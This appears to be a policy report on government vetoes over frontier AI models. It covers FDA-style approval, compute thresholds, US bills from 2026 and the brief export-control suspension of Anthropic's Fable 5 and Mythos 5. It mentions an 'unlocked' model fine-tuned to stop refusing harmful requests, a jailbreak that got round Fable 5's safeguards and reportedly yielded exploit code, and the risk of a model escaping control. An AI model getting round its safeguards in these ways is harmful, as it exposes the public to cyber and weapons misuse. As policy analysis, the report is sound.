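Drugs did not meet all these conditions when regulation began. Legislators had to define "new drug", and medicine took a century or more to learn which side effects to look for. Carpenter and Ezell therefore treat the poor fit with AI as a current problem, not necessarily a permanent one. The main obstacles they see are the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and development and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

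### One base model, five products

Trial results still apply to a drug years later because the molecule stays the same, but a model can change the day after approval. Its developer or a customer can fine-tune it, training it a little further on new data. A customer can also put the unchanged model inside agent software that gives it tools and lets it carry out long tasks.

Imagine that a developer wins approval for a chat assistant. A year later the same base model is inside five products.

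| Product | Have the parameters changed? | Has the use changed? |
|---|---|---|
| The chat assistant, as approved | No | No |
| A hospital note-writer, which a supplier fine-tuned on medical records | Yes | Yes |
| A coding agent with control of a computer and access to the internet | No | Yes |
| An updated assistant, which the developer trained further and sells under the old name | Yes | No |
| An unlocked copy, which someone trained to stop refusing harmful requests | Yes | Depends on the user |

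A rule that required fresh approval whenever the parameters changed would not cover the coding agent, which may be able to do far more damage than the assistant. A rule based on new uses would not cover the updated assistant. Applying both rules would cover every change in the table, but would also require approval when a law firm fine-tunes a model to match its house style.

Carpenter warns that too broad a definition raises the cost of regulation and spreads inspectors so thinly that they miss real dangers. An agency with 200 reviewers and 20 base models can assign ten reviewers to each model, but only two to each product if every model becomes five products that all need review. He thinks low-rank adaptation makes this problem more realistic, because training a small set of extra parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged is much cheaper than retraining the whole model. The number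 of products could grow even faster if models began to build other models.

A more selective rule would require a short, fixed set of tests after each change. The developer would need a full review only if the results got worse by a set amount or the product gained a new kind of access, such as control of a computer. The note-writer might then need only the short tests, while the coding agent would need the full review. No such rule would deal with the unlocked copy, because the person who made it won't apply for approval. Carpenter and Ezell mention research on models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but consider it an open question how far such research can solve the problem.

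The definition of the product also affects how much evidence the regulator has. If 3,000 independent tests of one product produce no dangerous failure, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If testers split those 3,000 tests evenly among five versions that are too different to compare, each version gets only 600 tests, and the limit rises to about one in 200. Likewise, an incident report about one version after release may be weak evidence about another.

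### How the FDA handles changing software

The FDA already deals with a smaller version of this problem in medical devices that use AI. *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA had approved more than 800 of these devices by May 2024. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but it can avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking another authorisation.

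The FDA's webinar on these plans, *Final Guidance* (2025), gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to work faster if its accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer therefore needs no new submission to introduce a version that is 20 per cent faster and equally accurate. It does have to apply again to change the dose of the imaging drug that patients receive with the device, because the plan doesn't mention this change, which could affect safety.

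A frontier developer could have a similar plan for the updated assistant, with a limit on dangerous capabilities instead of a minimum accuracy. But the FDA requires changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use, and advises manufacturers to propose only a few specific changes that they can verify. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its developer often can't predict how further training will change it.

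The FDA hasn't settled how to treat devices built on generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance (FDA, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). No device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. The options for controlling changes range from a note in the manufacturer's own records to FDA permission in advance, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

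Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that current rules require a manufacturer to check a medical device again after a design change, but the performance of generative AI may drift without one. The FDA is therefore considering periodic retesting. It is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. It has good reason to be reluctant, because many studies of approved drugs remain unfinished.

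### Who would apply for approval

Under the FDA's discussion paper, the company that makes the finished device is responsible for evaluating it as a whole, and the FDA would not separately approve the underlying model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the device maker may have limited access to proprietary information about the model it has bought, even though that model may determine what the device refuses to do.

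The FDA suggests that model developers could send it a confidential file, which device makers could cite in their applications. Filing would not amount to approval of the model, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Filing would be voluntary, so a developer with few medical customers might not do it.

A veto over frontier models would put the responsibility on the developer instead. The developer has the money and knowledge to test the base model, but can't foresee everything its customers will build with it. Carpenter and Ezell say regulators may also want to approve what these customers do, though they often lack the expertise, resources and inside information to run rigorous tests. There may also be a huge number of customers, and Carpenter asks whether the agency that regulates base models could oversee them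 too.

Developers are easier to find because the rising cost of training favours a few large companies, which can afford to keep records and answer a regulator's questions. Cheaper training methods could bring in many smaller organisations that can't afford to do this.

### Which models a law would cover

Lawmakers have to define which models count as frontier models, and their definitions differ. The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". It presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it lets the European Commission add models below that threshold. California's frontier AI law of 2025 starts at 10²⁶ operations and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in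 the US Senate in 2025, also starts at 10²⁶. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires government approval before release.

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be subject to Europe's strictest duties but not to the Californian law. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed both computing thresholds but, with no revenue, would avoid California's heaviest duties.

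These laws must also deal with modified models. California counts the computing power used in later training towards a model's total, and requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. If the base model in the example took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, that threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of that, so the modification that produced the unlocked copy would fall far below the threshold.

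Any sharp threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that abrupt categories encourage manufacturers to design products around the boundary instead of the risk. The Chamber represents companies that would prefer lighter rules, but its point applies equally to an AI developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶.

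### No prescribers and few examiners

When the FDA approves a drug, it can rely on others to control how patients use it. A doctor decides who should take a prescription drug and can be sued for negligence. Insurers and hospitals keep lists, called formularies, of the drugs they will cover or supply. Most customers of an AI company can start using a model without anyone judging whether it suits them. An AI regulator would have to do some of this work itself or write conditions of use into its approvals.

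Approval regulation would also need staff. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners at American government agencies in 2022, although the labour statistics behind that figure appear to include some who work for banks. Regulators receive hundreds or even thousands of measurements from each large bank every quarter. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote, nothing similar existed for frontier developers, whose records of their own tests were inconsistent and incomplete.

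The conditions for approval regulation may not yet hold partly because governments did not regulate the AI industry earlier. Regulated companies set up compliance departments, which collect data and explain the business to officials. A government that waits for AI companies to set up such departments before regulating them might wait indefinitely.

### Learning from lighter rules

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a regulator could learn much of what it needs to know from registration, reporting and similar rules. Carpenter lists questions that a registration scheme might help answer, such as how much useful evidence a minimal disclosure rule produces and what each further requirement costs. The regulator could also learn about evasion. If 30 developers register and inspectors find four others that should have, the regulator knows that at least four in 34 are breaking the rule, and can plan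 on the assumption that the true share is higher.

Drug regulation developed partly in this way. Carpenter argues that the FDA built much of its method for judging effectiveness while reviewing drugs for safety under the 1938 law. When Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, officials already knew something about how to assess it. Change control plans are a more recent example. According to Covington, the first appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them or the FDA had issued formal guidance.

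Some of the conditions have changed since 2024. That year, Carpenter and Ezell pointed to staff responsible for documenting catastrophic risk work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest developers are now easier to identify and question, because European and Californian rules require them to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Testing is also somewhat more visible, although a regulator learns much less from a published summary than it would from access to every test. The product has probably become harder to define, because developers increasingly sell models as agents that use other software. Nobody yet plays the role for AI models that doctors play for drugs.

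Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms may arrive before a regulator using their approach has learned enough to prevent them. Congress tightened drug law after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, but a country might not recover from an AI catastrophe well enough to apply the lesson. Yet they reject the idea that an imagined disaster automatically justifies the strictest rule, because a regulator should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

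The expected harm from delaying a veto depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that costs $200 billion, and a veto would halve that chance. Five years of lighter rules would then add about $5 billion in expected harm. Waiting would still be better if an early, badly designed veto cost the public more than $1 billion a year in delayed benefits. The case for an early veto would be much stronger if the disaster were permanent, or if a regulator already knew enough to design a tolerable veto.

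A government could also try a narrow veto early and repeal it if it failed. Carpenter thinks AI rules may be easier to reverse than drug rules for some time, because companies, professions and regulators haven't yet organised themselves around rules for AI. He adds that this idea still needs testing. Companies would have more reason to defend a veto against repeal the longer it lasted, because they would have invested more in meeting its requirements.

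## Bills in the US Congress that would let the government block a model

By the start of December 2026, members of Congress had several plans for blocking a dangerous AI model, but none had become law. Two bills, the American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act, had been introduced in the House. Three senators were negotiating a draft, and Representative Pramila Jayapal had published a framework for a National AI Charter Act. Anthropic had privately shared its own draft with members of Congress.

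| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | Who must prove what | The clock | If the government is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA), which also sees the developer's own results | The NSA, through its recommendations | The developer must hand over the model and generally follow the recommendations | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 | The developer may release the model |
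| FRONTIER Act | The developer; the largest also need a licensed outside verifier | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | The Secretary must show an imminent catastrophic risk | A first order lasts up to 45 days, a final one 90 | The model goes on sale, or the order lapses |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Still in dispute in September | The government, subject to challenge in court | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
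| National AI Charter framework | Government facilities | A federal authority | The developer must show that the system is safe | No deadline reported | The system stays off the market |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The department must show a near-term risk of severe harm | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | The model goes on sale |

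Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has called demands for AI regulation a hoax, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted on the override, Democrats voting together would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

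### Reviews before release

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants testing to be compulsory. In June he complained that the president's new order on AI security was purely voluntary and "lacks real teeth" (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*). He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence.

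MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also hand over information about its training, safety tests and planned uses. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before going ahead. Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace this review.

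The deadline addresses Sacks's complaint about queues, but it would let some models go on sale without a complete review. In the earlier example, three developers submitted 18 models a year to an agency that could review only 12. Under this bill, each model would wait about two months at most, but six a year would go on sale before their review was complete. The bill's effect would also depend on when the 30 days began. A developer could gain by sending incomplete records if the period began with the first submission, while the NSA could delay the start if the period began only once it was satisfied that it had everything.

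Other bills focus on giving the government access to models. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. For a model that earns $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, the minimum fine would be less than half a per cent of revenue. The bill's text (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) defines a frontier model by the dangerous tasks it performs well, or could perform well after modification, rather than by computing power. Senator Ted Cruz blocked a separate bill that would have created an AI Safety Board and given the government 45 days' access to a model.

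Access to a model gives the government evidence, but it amounts to a veto only if officials can act on what they find. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, according to the text on Congress.wiki, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme, and would set a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. A developer's right to release a model would therefore depend on taking part in the programme, whatever the results.

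Jayapal's framework goes much further. A company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority, both renewable every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. This approval requirement is a veto over release, whereas the charter is permission to operate in the industry. The framework also covers union seats on boards and the separation of AI companies from cloud providers, so a legislator could support the veto but reject the rest. The framework was still not a bill on 28 November, and it doesn't define "AI company".

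### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space and Technology committees (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

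The US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but developers would not need permission to release a model. The model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a nuclear or biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

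If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, it takes effect at once, and the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. If the developer asks on 11 March, the Secretary must rule by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the Secretary has issued a final order by then. A final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, which requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

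At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, although an officer chosen by the Secretary may preside. Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final order, except on constitutional claims, so a developer could wait more than six weeks before a judge considered the case. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge could overturn an order that was arbitrary or unlawful but would not reconsider from scratch whether the model was dangerous. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspended it.

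An order against one model also covers versions the developer fine-tunes from it and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it.

The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An agency citing such a risk could no longer improvise with other powers, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic.

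Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would require companies to keep the technical ability to turn off their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents.

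### A judge before the block

Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

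The two proposals differ most in whether the model stays available during a dispute. The FRONTIER Act would keep it off the market until the developer wins or the order lapses, while Anthropic's draft would leave it available until the department persuades a judge to block it. Going to a judge needn't be slow if the department already has its evidence, because federal judges can issue a temporary order within hours in an emergency.

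The Senate draft apparently falls between the two. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating it with Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report on the draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under the draft, according to that report, developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have, and no text was public in mid-September. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda when the Democratic majority takes over in January.

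### Should the power be this narrow?

The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that officials know little about a new model and may have bad reasons for stopping it. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the measures applied until a judge suspended them. Under the draft, officials would have to wait for a judge's ruling before blocking a model, and most models would face no delay. The high thresholds further limit officials' discretion, because it would be hard to present a complaint about misinformation as a near-term threat to 50 lives. The draft also resembles the safeguards that Mark and Scher list for licensing speech, since the government must justify the block and a court takes part from the start.

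Supporters can add that the government would still receive evidence, because covered developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and submit to regular outside review. Truthout reported that Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had been promoting since June. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in how demanding they are.

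Truthout calls the draft lax and warns of a conflict of interest if AI companies pay their own evaluators. It also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who argued before the draft became public that rules must change companies' incentives to test their products and fix problems. A high threshold leaves those incentives unchanged for many harms. If criminals used a model in 1,000 separate attacks that cost $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but the FRONTIER Act's wording applies the $1 billion threshold to single incidents, and none of these attacks would come near it.

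The requirement of imminence is hardest to defend for open-weight models. A terrorist group might need a year to build a weapon with a model's help. The government can keep the weights from the group only by acting before release, when the attack is still distant and a judge may not consider the risk near-term. The FRONTIER Act gives officials more latitude because it defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and an official could argue that the risk begins on the day of release. A late block matters much less for a model that runs on its developer's servers, since a judge can still halt the model once warning signs appear.

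### What the default rule does

The default rule determines what happens to a model when the regulator does nothing or the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a new model is 95 per cent likely to be safe, and a test passes 95 per cent of safe models and 15 per cent of unsafe ones. Of 2,000 such models, 1,900 would be safe and 100 unsafe. The test would pass 1,805 of the safe models and 15 of the unsafe ones, so a model that passed would be 99.2 per cent likely to be safe. It would fail the other 95 safe models and 85 unsafe ones, so a model that failed would be 47 per cent likely to be unsafe.

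| Model | Chance that it is unsafe | Approval needs 99% confidence | State may block above 50% danger | State may block above 10% danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | 5% | Stays off the market | Goes on sale | Goes on sale |
| Passed the test | 0.8% | Goes on sale | Goes on sale | Goes on sale |
| Failed the test | 47% | Stays off the market | Goes on sale | State can block it |

Under the approval rule, a developer must test a model before selling it, and 15 of the 100 unsafe models reach the public. If the state may block a model only when the danger exceeds 50 per cent, it can't block even one that failed the test, and all 100 unsafe models may go on sale.

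Under approval regulation, 95 of the 180 refused models are safe. By the formula given earlier, a limit of 50 per cent implies that wrongful approval and wrongful refusal are equally bad, while requiring 99 per cent confidence implies that wrongful approval is 99 times as bad. Leaving aside delay and the cost of testing, refusing every model that fails does more good than harm if a wrongful approval is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

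The 50 per cent limit is only an illustration. The FRONTIER Act sets no percentage, and Baker Botts' account of Anthropic's draft mentions none. A court might well accept a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as a foreseeable and material risk. The state could then block a model that had failed the test, but an untested model would still go on sale. A developer would usually do better not to test, because passing would gain it nothing and failing could block its release. A lower limit therefore makes the power to block more useful, but it doesn't give developers a reason to produce the evidence the state would need to use that power.

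For that reason both proposals need separate duties to test and disclose. The FRONTIER Act would make larger developers assess each frontier model under a published safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit. Any developer releasing a frontier model would have to publish the results of the risk assessments it had carried out under such a framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier, which would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Violating these duties could cost up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance.

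These duties can make a developer test a model, but they give it less reason than an approval rule would to use a good test. Suppose a careless test passes 60 per cent of unsafe models and 95 per cent of safe ones. A pass would then give only 96.8 per cent confidence that the model is safe. If approval required 99 per cent, the developer would have to find a better test. Under a disclosure rule, it could publish the result and release the model unless an auditor or verifier objected. The verifier must report at least every six months, so a developer that released a model every two months could release three between regular reports. To cover such releases, the Act requires an extra report within seven days if the verifier decides that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier finding.

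### Which proposals are approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The National AI Charter framework clearly meets that definition for high-risk systems. The American AI Security Act is a weaker form of approval regulation, because developers generally have to satisfy the NSA before release, but a model counts as approved if the NSA doesn't respond within a set period of at most 60 days. The Act would create a full veto only if the NSA could recommend that a developer not release a model at all.

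The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft combine disclosure duties with an emergency power. They are not approval regulation, because a developer that complies with those duties can release a model without waiting for the government to respond. The AI Kill Switch Act also leaves the release decision to the developer. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would forbid a class of systems without judging each one on its test results. The Senate draft would become approval regulation only if its final text made developers wait for the government to review their tests.

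Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws that are less strict. None of the reported changes would make a developer wait for government approval.

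## The American pre-release reviews of 2026

Congress was still working on its bills when the Trump administration took a frontier model off the market. The administration had no approval statute, so it used voluntary testing, private requests and export controls.

The episode began in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The announcement alarmed some federal officials and led the White House to support safety measures it had previously resisted, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). InfoQ (2026) reported that by June Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. It matters who gets the model first, because attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders can repair.

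On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, compared the review the administration was considering with the process for "an FDA drug". A leaked draft of the executive order would have given the government access to a model for 90 days. The White House pulled the order on 21 May, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026), which mentions unconfirmed reports of lobbying calls by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. On 2 June Trump signed a revised version, which cut the access period to 30 days but otherwise differed little from the leaked draft.

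### Executive Order 14409

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

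The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model was covered, and could then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to selected security companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. It also doesn't specify what happens if the NSA finds something alarming. Under section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting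 requirement" for new models.

Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement by this order anyway, because he would have needed a new law or existing statutory power, and the order cites none. The order also creates no rights that a court could enforce, so if the NSA kept a model for 40 days, the developer would need some other legal ground to object.

The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

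### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, one week into the 60 days, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release.

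The US government tested Fable before the framework existed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards before launch.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter forbade the company to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including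 Americans.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Sacks's account that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the administration imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

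Anthropic said the technique had yielded a few simple vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight could do it. If so, the suspension kept very little from attackers. But this evidence covers only one technique and comes from the company with the most to gain from it. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so officials could still worry that a better jailbreak would unlock everything Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic replied that no tester had found such a universal jailbreak, though it expected someone eventually would.

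The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public went 19 days without Fable 5.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the controls to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5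 export restrictions*.

### Is using a model an export?

This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department had already used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China.

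Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited, both of which require an export. The first covers technology for military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. A model's weights would probably qualify as technology, but ordinary users never receive them, only answers sent from Anthropic's computers. The Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and concluded that potential access alone is not a release of technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to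 remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

The government could answer that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because export rules treat comparable software more leniently. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein finds more plausible the theory that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That theory would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers.

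The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later. Even if the order was lawful, it was a poor substitute for a release veto, because a developer that could verify its users' citizenship could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, however dangerous the model was.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the plan on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It said the limited release was the best way to work with the administration towards wider access, but that it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default. The restricted stage lasted two weeks.

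Reports of the GPT-5.6 release describe a request and don't mention a legal order like the one Anthropic received. De Mooy (2026) suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers probably decided resisting would hurt them more than complying. The suspension of Fable 5 may have made a second formal order unnecessary, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its newest models overnight.

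The administration's later restriction of GPT-5.6 weakens the suspicion that the government was only punishing Anthropic, since it had no such quarrel with OpenAI. The suspicion had some basis, because the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The administration also treated OpenAI more gently, delaying a launch instead of shutting down a product that customers were already using.

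### The secret framework and the September accord

In early August the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time but would not reveal what it contained or who had seen it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The next day officials went through it with a handful of companies and told them it would stay private. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

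Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that companies left out of the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew little about. Secrecy may also give the briefed companies a head start, according to a complaint relayed in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

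On 29 September Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary agreement under which companies monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, and submit to outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the approach "self-policing". Unlike the June order, the accord relies on companies and their auditors to examine a model before release. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

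Outsiders can't tell how many models the government reviewed in the autumn, or what the reviews found, unless the developers announce it. The Commerce Department's testing centre might once have published this information, but De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments days after Trump signed the June order. By November the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

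### Security review or disguised licence?

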